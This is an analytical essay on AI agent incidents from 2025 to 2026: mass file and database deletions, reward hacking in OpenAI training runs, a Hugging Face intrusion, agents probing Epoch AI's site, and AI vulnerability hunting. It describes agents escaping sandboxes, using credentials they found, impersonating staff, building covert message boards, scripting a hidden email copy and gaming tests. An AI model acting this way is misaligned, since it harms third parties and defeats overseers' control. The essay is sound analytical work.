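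In the second case, a developer claimed in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows computer in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent had been repairing software that analyses past stock option prices. Most of the work had gone well, and one remaining job was to rebuild a test environment. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that this environment contained junctions, which are links that look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. It also damaged the project's stored history beyond recovery, and other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. The original post has disappeared from Reddit, so the details are hard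 to check.

Neither agent sought access, and as far as the reports show, neither broke an instruction. An inexperienced programmer might have made either mistake. Antipov also puts much of the blame for the Opus 5 case on the developer's access setup, which lacked isolation, restricted roles and manual approval.

### Which precautions would have worked

If the access view is right, ordinary precautions would have prevented most of this damage. The table gives a judgement for each case. A precaution counts as successful if it would have prevented lasting loss, even if the agent had still sent the command.

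| Case | Narrower credential | Separate backups | Confirmation step | Undo period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, but only with a separate test database | Not needed, since the user recovered the data | Probably, if only the user could answer | Yes; rollback served as one |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Yes | No, because the harm was lost service | Probably, if a second person had to approve | Perhaps a shorter outage |
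| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, if limited to managing domains | Yes, and with less disruption if within reach | Yes, if the agent could not answer it | Yes |
| Opus 5 database, July 2026 | Yes, if read-only, but the task included changing the database | Yes, if complete and recent | Doubtful, because the command looked harmless | Yes, if it covered changes inside the database |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Yes, if limited to the test folder | Yes | Doubtful, unless the user spotted the junctions | Yes, if the system kept deleted files |

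In every case, at least one precaution would probably have worked, and none of these precautions is new or specific to AI. This is good support for the access view, although it is easier to choose the right precaution after an accident than before one.

The conditions in the table matter too. A confirmation step works only if the user understands what they are confirming. The Prisma command that emptied the Opus 5 developer's database is called "migrate diff", which sounds as though it only compares two things, so a developer asked to approve it could easily have said yes. The agent must also be unable to answer for the user. Docker points out that an agent can read a "yes or no" prompt and reply "yes" within milliseconds. Crane therefore wants services to require approval through a separate channel, such as a text message, before they delete anything important.

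Backups and undo periods have the advantage of working even when nobody noticed the danger in time, but they protect only against deletion. A backup can't make a customer list or a password private again once an agent has posted it in public, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did leave secrets in public places. Denying the agent access to the information protects much better against that kind of harm.

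Docker describes one way to do this. The agent works in a sandbox that contains the project's files but no credentials. When it contacts an outside service, the request goes through a separate program that checks whether the destination is on an approved list and adds the credential. The agent can use the credential for approved purposes but never sees it, so the agent cannot copy it or use it elsewhere. Someone still has to choose what the credential allows.

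Increasingly, another agent may be the one granting permissions. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode's reviewing model detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Least privilege is supposed to remove the need to rely on an agent's judgement, but it still partly depends on that judgement when agents grant the permissions.

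### What tight permissions cost

Tight permissions make agents less useful. Anthropic found sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users who must instead approve every command cannot start a large task and walk away, which is a large part of what an agent is for. Anthropic counts about 25% more proposed code changes among business customers who adopted auto mode, but keen users may have adopted it sooner, so the mode may not account for the whole difference.

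Approval requests also protect much less when they are frequent. Anthropic suspected that people approve them by reflex, and an experiment it commissioned supported this. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, swapped an obviously dangerous command into one approval request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after seeing 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

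The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own data. Anthropic's stake in auto mode is another reason for caution. But the decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because every tester worked under the same artificial conditions.

Many users avoid approval requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules broad enough to have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off. A company may believe that a person approves each risky command when that person approved all of them months ago. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because engineers tired of the requests were moving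 towards skipping the checks entirely.

People do pay attention to some approval requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. The difference may be partly because plans are easier to disagree with, but it still suggests that confirmation works better when it is rare and concerns something the user can judge. This fits IANS's advice to base approvals on how much damage an action could do, rather than on the type of task.

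Automatic review takes less effort from the user, but it also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, Anthropic's reviewing model missed 17%. Anthropic called automatic review an improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for people who read each request carefully. It still recommends that users check the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

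A few days after the incident, Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and used it every day. He worried that every existing tool is built on the assumption that a human is watching.

### Ignored instructions and borrowed keys

The main objection to the access view is that some of these agents did things they had been told not to do, or obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing. The agent at PocketOS had standing rules against destructive commands and guessing, and it searched for a key to carry out its plan. If an employee had done either of these things, the employer would hardly blame the access settings.

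The usual reply is that an instruction isn't an enforceable limit. Guillaume Ross, one of IANS's experts, compares it to telling an employee never to do something. No sensible company would assume that the employee will therefore never do it. Crane likewise calls system prompts, the standing instructions that a harness gives a model, "advisory, not enforcing". Written rules also have gaps. The rule against destructive actions that the PocketOS agent quoted in its confession refers to git commands, which manage a code project's history, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. A credential without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the agent whether or not anyone had thought to forbid the deletion.

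Limits in the agent's software can fail as well. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the feature meant to restrain the agent. A limit in the credential or the database would not have depended on Cursor working properly.

The reply is more convincing as design advice than as an account of where the fault lies. IANS holds that the core failure at PocketOS was human design and not rogue AI behaviour, yet it also compares the agent to an insider with unchecked authority. Companies restrict insiders' access, and they also hold insiders responsible for how they use it. If a contractor took a key from a colleague's unlocked drawer and used it to clear out the wrong storeroom, the contractor would be at fault as well as whoever left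 the drawer unlocked.

That conduct also affects how much access is too much. PocketOS's token did no harm while it sat in a file that nobody had a reason to open. An agent that searches for credentials when it is blocked can, in effect, use every forgotten key on the machine, so a company has to consider everything the agent might find as well as what it is given. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says an agent cannot "go rogue" there. But the PocketOS agent got round Railway's existing safeguards by using a token from the disk to call the older API directly. OpenAI's agents escaped even a purpose-built sandbox once they began looking for flaws in it. Least privilege reduces what an agent can find in such a search, but excessive access does not explain why the agent started searching.

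## The case that training teaches agents to work around limits

An agent may search for other people's keys because training rewarded workarounds of that sort. People who hold this view expect agents to exceed their authority more often as they become more capable and persistent, unless developers change the training. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking and predicts that reward hacking will become more common and more severe without remedies. It puts the worst losses so far at thousands of dollars and argues that they are this small only because people still give models small jobs.

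Willison gave a similar explanation in early August 2026, before OpenAI published its findings. He wrote that in this kind of training, a developer gives the model a goal, lets it take any steps that achieve the goal, and adds safety behaviour much later. He admitted that he knew little about how companies do this in practice.

### Why a few broken tasks can matter

Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt's score with the average for attempts at the same task. Suppose 100 agents try an impossible task, and one breaks into another system and scores 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.01, so the break-in is 0.99 above it and each other attempt is 0.01 below. Training then pushes the model strongly towards the break-in and slightly away from what the other 99 agents did, even if some of them stopped and reported the problem.

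If the task instead has a legitimate solution, and 90 of the 100 agents find it while one cheats, the average is 0.91. The cheating attempt then scores only 0.09 above the average, the same as each of the 90 honest ones. The numbers are invented and real methods differ in detail, but the comparison shows why impossible tasks may do more harm than their share of the training suggests. The effect disappears if all 100 agents fail, because every score then equals the average and the model learns nothing from the attempts.

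Developers can't easily keep faulty tasks out of training. OpenAI tries to repair them, but says that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the size of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of past training and tests for similar behaviour. The earliest precursor it describes dates from May 8, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access and could not open the files, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make the package server fetch the files for it, a technique called server-side request forgery. The attempt failed but inadvertently left a file on the server.

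Four days later, in another training run, an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On May 13, an agent in the same experiment that did have internet access used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token to look for the file on Hugging Face's website. Meanwhile, other agents found notes on the server and began leaving their own. They didn't have to break in, because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials.

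On May 26, more than six weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's agents in an unrelated run found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face through strangers' accounts. One agent also set up a small program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the attack.

The May episodes show agents exceeding their tasks during training, but they don't show that training taught them to. The May 8 attempt failed, so it probably earned no reward, and the agent must already have had some tendency to try such things. Two other cases are better evidence because OpenAI confirms that the workaround earned a reward in both.

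In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the hidden original and check whether the outputs matched. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment that held the original, gained access to the code and submitted an exact copy. In the other, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site that ran on the local machine, with an update time of 12:00 on April 22, 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with administrator privileges, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time. This produced the result the instruction asked for, and training reinforced the method too.

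OpenAI also found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model that drove the July attack. Cheating also rose, though the vast majority of it was milder, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but its more serious forms, such as passing on data the agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents was rewarded.

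The view predicts a rise during training, but other changes during training could also produce one. A more capable model may find more ways around limits without being any more willing to use them. The measurements also depend on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, so agents that became more explicit would seem to behave worse even if their behavior stayed the same. A better test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the rewarded workarounds and one without. OpenAI's report describes no such comparison. The library and timestamp cases show that the mechanism operated in real training, but how much of the rise it explains is unknown.

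Training is easier to connect with the July message board. The research model was in training while the earlier board existed and agents could reach the internet through the package server. OpenAI thinks this kind of learning probably made it more obvious to the agents in the ExploitGym test that they could use the server as a message board.

### Persistence and the unsolved tasks

OpenAI wants its models to keep working on hard problems, and it found that they rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Over time, however, they often turned to methods that were not allowed. When the company checked how this related to task difficulty, it found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 of 898 (22%) that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

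Some of the 198 may be unsolved because they are very hard, not because they are impossible. The difference may not matter much to the agent, which keeps failing either way and so has reason to look for something else.

Part of the difference behind the 93% must come from how long the agents work. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, whereas one that can't solve it keeps working for hours and has more time to come across the board. That part of the difference would exist even if both agents were equally willing to break the rules.

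Agents didn't need an impossible task to join the board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the overwhelming majority of agents active on the board had impossible tasks, but that a number with solvable tasks had found it and joined in. Having an impossible task probably wasn't enough to make an agent join, either. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, but only roughly 1,200 agents joined the board. It is unknown how many of the rest found the board and refused to join.

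OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board. This comparison is closer to an experiment than the figure on unsolved tasks, because OpenAI chose how much reasoning each agent could do. If it did so without regard to the difficulty of the task, the longer allowance itself probably caused some of the extra participation. But this is evidence about the effect of running agents for longer, not direct evidence of what training had taught them. A developer could reduce the risk by giving agents less time, but they would then be less able to do the long, difficult work for which people want persistent agents. Some of the allowances in the test went far beyond what OpenAI offers its customers.

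### Evidence from other experiments

An experiment by DeepMind suggests that cheating can also spread without further training. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen sobre conductas* reports that DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematical problems. When one agent found a flaw in the set-up, others copied it, and in 27 minutes the group had "solved" 34 notoriously difficult problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question in algebra. About a quarter of the agents objected. They checked the false proofs, warned the others, organised a boycott and complained to the organisers. In the end, the objectors outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14.

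OpenAI's agents behaved very differently in July. According to George Ingebretsen, whom Cadena 3 quotes on METR's report, only five or six considered raising the alarm, and none did. The two groups had different tasks and different people to complain to, so training may not be the reason. The DeepMind result makes it hard to claim that capable agents always join in. It also supports OpenAI's conclusion that "agents adopting goals from one another" helped cause the July attack. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes the company's list of causes, which also includes reward hacking, unauthorised communication and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.

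Collections of examples are less useful for judging how common the behaviour is. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, offered prizes in August and September 2025 for clear, reproducible cases of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report that it received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. Entrants were looking for striking cases, so neither number measures how often an ordinary agent does such things.

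The UK government's AI Security Institute came closer to measuring a rate, though by accident. In July 2026 it ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the paper that Willison quotes. If each instance came from a separate attempt, the rate was about 16%. Most of the reported incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI's training. But the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against hacking, and it had not designed the challenges to find out why agents overstep.

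METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined what agents inside AI companies could do if they tried. According to the notice for Trajectory Labs' *Could Frontier Labs’ Internal Agents Already Go Rogue?*, a talk by a METR researcher, the report concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have avoided human detection indefinitely. These are judgements about what was possible, not measurements of how often it happened. The missed warnings at OpenAI fit these conclusions fairly well, since staff noticed the message board weeks before they stopped the agents.

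### The Trajectory Labs experiment

In October 2026 the AI safety company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. It asked for the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The ten problems did not exist, as Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* explains. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI says it has not independently verified this. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, the safeguards in Google's service were on, and the prompt repeatedly told the agents never to give up or stop.

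The agents could visit Epoch AI's real website to look for the answers. On October 20 about 40 of them began searching it for administrator credentials and restricted test logs. (Punto Informatico puts the number at 80, which may be the total for the whole experiment.) Epoch AI's staff noticed the traffic and opened a channel through which the agents could write to them. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages. In some of the messages they posed as Epoch AI employees or as auditors who needed the test data. They also tried SQL injection, which means entering database commands on a website in the hope that the site will run them.

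Epoch AI learned of the experiment the next day and agreed to let Trajectory Labs continue with a local copy of the site. Some agents recognised that it was a copy and found the internet address of the real server. Trajectory Labs blocked that address, and the agents found another. It then blocked all direct connections, and one agent read the site through an outside service that fetches web pages. The agents also turned a store of software packages into a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done, and used it to exchange ways around the restrictions. In a last round with no internet access, some still tried to disable a mock control that appeared to be blocking the network. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on November 2.

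In its defence, Google says it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. It admits it should have asked Epoch AI for permission first and taken more precautions.

If Trajectory Labs has named the model correctly, another company's agents responded to an impossible task in much the same way as OpenAI's, with some safeguards on. This makes it less likely that a peculiarity of one OpenAI training run explains the behaviour. But the prompt seriously complicates this evidence, because it explicitly ordered the agents never to stop, while their user may have left the limits unstated. Only a comparison with agents given the same task and an ordinary prompt would show how much the order contributed, and none of the three press reports mentions one.

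An earlier case, also involving Gemini, ended differently. In May 2026, during tests by the security firm Irregular, agents running an unspecified version of the model broke into three companies' systems. Google says the model ended each intrusion once it determined that it was inside a real company. Willison commented that Gemini was "apparently less determined than other models". Google had reason to present the episode favourably, and did not disclose it until a newspaper asked. But if its account is right, a model capable of breaking in can still stop, so greater capability doesn't have to bring more overreach.

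### The email-copying scripts

A case that OpenAI disclosed on November 18, 2026 fits the view less well, because the agent's real task presented no obstacle. In a training run on October 17, an internal research model had to write a document about someone's health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the harness replaced the session record with a summary. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, notes that the summary was correct and still described the fitness document. The agent nevertheless began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned. When it found none, it assumed that a "colleague" had reset the environment and began writing a replacement that would add a hidden recipient to an outgoing email.

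Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, reports that the agent called this recipient an "attacker" in its reasoning and carried on even after seeing its real task again. The scripts never ran and no email went out. OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught the case.

The word "attacker" may hint at why the agent did this. Developers train agents to resist manipulation by showing them attacks, and a typical one is secretly copying someone's emails to an outsider. A model that has seen many such exercises might start acting one out when it loses track of its task. This is speculation. If it's right, training meant to make the agent safer would have given it the example for the unsafe action, whereas in the cases of the library and the timestamp, training rewarded an action that OpenAI did not want.

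### Was July a rare accident?

OpenAI describes the July attack as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own goals. If that is right, the attack is weak evidence of what agents will usually do.

But none of the three ingredients was rare at OpenAI. More than a fifth of the tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. In another case, thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The agents had permission only to read web pages, but found a way to use that access to write. Clark (2026), in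 *Import AI 472*, dates this to mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and wonders whether agent escapes are "the new normal". Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

The reported totals are larger but less certain. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

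None of these totals comes with a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, and OpenAI's review alone covered millions of runs. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found only six runs in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems. Overreach can be rare per run and still happen often, because companies run so many agents. OpenAI seems to be right that an attack on the scale of July's is unusual, but the behaviour that led to that attack is not unusual.

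The objection that some prompts demand persistence is strong against the Trajectory Labs experiment. It is much weaker against the July attack, because the agents' instructions had ruled out other routes.

### Useful shortcuts and possible remedies

OpenAI's remark that users often want shortcuts is harder to answer. Searching a project's version history for an old solution is good work when a programmer does it on the job, but may be cheating when an agent does it in a test. In the DeepMind experiment, some of the objecting agents could not get anyone's attention, so they told humans about the cheating through a tool meant for reporting software faults. Most people would be glad they did, though this was also an unintended use of a tool. Training that punished every unexpected method would remove much of what makes agents useful.

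A grader could instead check whether the agent stayed within its authority. In the timestamp task, it might reward the agent for reporting that the interface cannot set the time and penalize it for taking over the machine. Someone would have to specify what each of a very large number of tasks permits, and the specifications will have gaps. Even so, this would fix the worst feature of the current arrangement, which is that an honest report of failure and a failed break-in can both score zero.

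OpenAI says it plans to use additional graders in more of its training to penalise misaligned behaviour, train models to be more honest about their failures, and set severity thresholds at which it will intervene in a training run. It says it has already patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that fixing problems as they appear can work if each one leads the developer to the underlying cause. He says a company that repeatedly patches only the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". Penalizing only the overreach that a grader detects may also reward agents for hiding their overreach, as the July agents already tried to do.

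Wijk and colleagues did not examine training, so almost everything known about its role in the July attack comes from OpenAI. That may change, because OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

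## The case that security gains justify wide use of agents

Finding flaws in software takes persistence because most attempts fail, and OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent. Several AI companies and security firms want defenders to use such agents widely and soon. They believe that defenders who hold back will suffer more harm than the agents' occasional accidents would cause.

The argument starts from the many software flaws that nobody has found yet. In *Project Glasswing*, its April 2026 announcement of a programme for defenders, Anthropic explains that many flaws survive for years because few people have the skill to find them. Its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. Anthropic expects attackers to have similar models before long.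 OpenAI, quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*, predicts that within a few years the most capable models will probably find whatever vulnerabilities a project has. If so, a company that keeps agents away from its code avoids some accidents but may leave its flaws for an attacker to find first.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the agents they recommend, and most of the published figures come from them.

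### How an agent finds and proves a flaw

Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for checking one's own software, first reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes how an attacker might realistically get in and which parts of the code matter most. According to The Hacker News (2026), the owner can edit this model. The agent then identifies a suspected fault and checks whether an attacker could reach it. It tries to trigger the fault in an isolated environment, writes a repair and checks that it works. In *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI says people still decide which findings to investigate and which changes to apply.

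A flaw that Anthropic reported in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, illustrates such a hypothesis. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that the kernel sometimes passed on data about a new connection without copying it, then released the memory while another part of the processor might still be reading it. An attacker who got their own data into that memory in time could influence what the kernel did next. The order of operations is visible in the code, but someone still has to show that the bad timing can occur in practice. Anthropic says Claude wrote a working attack that took full control of certain Linux servers. The fix changed four lines so that the kernel waits for every reader to finish. The flaw dates from Linux 4.4, released in 2016, and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

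A reproducible test cuts down on false reports. Code that looks dangerous is often safe, since an earlier check may reject the harmful input or outsiders may have no way to reach the faulty line. If a test makes the program crash, the project's maintainers don't have to trust the agent's reasoning. They can run the test themselves, and again after the repair.

OpenAI applied this method to the Linux kernel in October 2026 and published the results in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of agents picked out the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group found 2,308 possible bugs there within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated virtual machines (computers simulated in software). More agents then built 1,169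 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, or full control of the machine. Some of these exploits relied on the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities, at a cost of about $1,280 each.

The testing stage probably discarded some real bugs along with the false ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3% of the candidates the agents failed to reproduce were apparently due to incorrect analysis. Many of the others may be real but hard to trigger.

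A successful test can also be misleading. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. The agents in ExploitGym had likewise looked for routes other than the specified vulnerability. No resulting harm was reported in the kernel work, and OpenAI responded by tightening the rules and adding an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

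### DARPA's competition

The best independent measurement comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, writes that the rules prohibited human interaction. Teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed, and repairing them.

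The organisers had planted 70 flaws in the software. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes on average for a repair. Because the organisers knew what they had planted, they could count the 16 flaws that every system missed. OpenAI cannot do this for the Linux kernel, since nobody knows how many flaws its agents missed. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have survived years of review.

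The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, a language in which memory errors are common. Little more than a year later, OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, which is mostly written in C, and wrote a patch for each. That suggests rapid progress, although kernel maintainers still have to judge most of those patches.

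DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be repairing a flaw, proving that one existed, or assessing someone else's report, so this figure is not the cost per repaired flaw.

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. In October 2025, Google announced that another of its agents, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, with people reviewing each one before submission.

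### Claimed, confirmed and severe

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities from these scans. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of these.

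The reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, judged 1,587 (91%) of the reported faults to be real and 1,094 (62%) to be of high or critical severity, matching or close to the model's estimates. The model was therefore much better at recognising faults than at judging their severity.

Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have been harder to convince. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to decide on nine. These results come from a single project, and a rejected report may still describe a harmless bug, but they show how much a success rate can depend on who checks the reports and whether anyone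 filters them first.

The largest figures come from Anthropic's partners, which found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic's scans found about 5,500 more, and more than 33,000 of the combined total are rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partner data come from only 33 organisations. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but organisations that found many vulnerabilities may have been more willing to answer its survey.

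Outsiders can't check most of these findings because companies seldom publish flaws in their private code. Mozilla's result is easier to assess. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The people who confirmed these flaws also maintain Firefox.

OpenAI launched its own programme for defenders, Daybreak, in May. In one part of it, Patch the Planet, human experts check each finding from OpenAI's models before it reaches a maintainer. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reports that engineers worked with 19 projects in the first week. OpenAI's current *Daybreak* page lists 65 projects, 1,885 issues and 458 repairs that maintainers have accepted. Acceptance shows that a maintainer thought the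 code needed changing, but the fault may have been minor.

OpenAI also says that Codex Security users have marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and that a separate automatic count exceeds 500,000. The smaller figure deserves more weight because a person judged each case.

| Work | Claimed | Confirmed, and by whom | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted flaws | Not given | 54 of 70, against the organisers' list | Not given |
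| Anthropic's partners, April to July 2026 | Not given | At least 129,000, reported by the partners | Over 33,000 high or critical, including Anthropic's own scans |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,587 of the 1,752 checked, mostly by outside firms | 1,094 of those 1,752 high or critical |
| Anthropic's reports to curl | 34 | 6, by maintainers, with 9 undecided | All 6 low |
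| OpenAI's Linux kernel run | 2,308 | 1,724 reproduced by OpenAI's agents | 948 give full control to someone who already has an account |
| Patch the Planet | 1,885 | 458 repairs accepted by maintainers | Not given |

Some announcements include even fewer details that readers can check. IBM and Red Hat claim to have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java software, but Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that they named none of the affected libraries and gave no severity scores.

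Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, thinks Anthropic has oversold its results. He found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of those added in 2026, and attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but its counts are a useful check on Anthropic's. The counts also leave out many flaws, because researchers customarily keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the maintainer can repair it, and flaws in a company's private systems may never enter the catalogue.

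Anthropic had listed 37,966 open-source findings by November 2 and marked 1,670 of them as duplicates. Garrity warns that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else will find the flaw first. He considers this a failure of the project, and it does make Anthropic's contribution smaller. But it also supports the argument for using agents, because an attacker could also find a flaw that several researchers find independently.

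OpenAI's kernel run is also fairly good evidence that leaving flaws alone does not keep them hidden, whatever one thinks of the companies' totals. By the end of its ten days of scanning and analysis, 61 of the 948 flaws it identified already had a repair in the main version of Linux, 43 had one in preparation, and people were publicly discussing another 299. Others therefore already knew about roughly two in five of the flaws. These figures do not show how quickly defenders can repair them.

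### Testing defences continuously

OpenAI also uses the Hugging Face intrusion to argue for using agents. It expects attackers to build similar groups of agents, so in its technical report it advises organisations to have their own agents attack their systems continuously. The agents would test security rules that should always hold, such as one that no test machine can reach the customer database. OpenAI argues that a single inspection is not enough because live systems change quickly and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap.

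OpenAI's own network had gaps of this kind. On July 19, agents noticed that the machine under their sandbox ran a version of Linux with a publicly known flaw. They fetched the published exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. In a separate run that day, agents using another model found key material and forging code that the earlier agents had left where anyone with access to the package server could read them. They used these to become administrators of the server again. Regular testing would probably have revealed both problems, though an ordinary scanner for outdated software might have caught the first.

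But finding a problem only helps if someone acts on it. OpenAI's responders recognised in June that agents were misusing the package server, and they let the run continue. They might have responded the same way to more warnings from testing agents.

Testing a live system is also riskier than checking a copy of its code. The agents in the kernel run attacked virtual machines, and people reviewed the results before sending them out. An agent that tests whether a production database is protected has to try to get into it, so a mistake could affect customers directly. The narrow credentials and separate backups that would have helped PocketOS would help here too, but a test with very narrow credentials may miss what an attacker could do with stolen credentials.

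### The skill that broke into Hugging Face

An agent that can find a flaw in its owner's software can also find one in someone else's. In June, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved defenders, by citing its score of 39.5% on the ExploitGym test, compared with 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking the same test.

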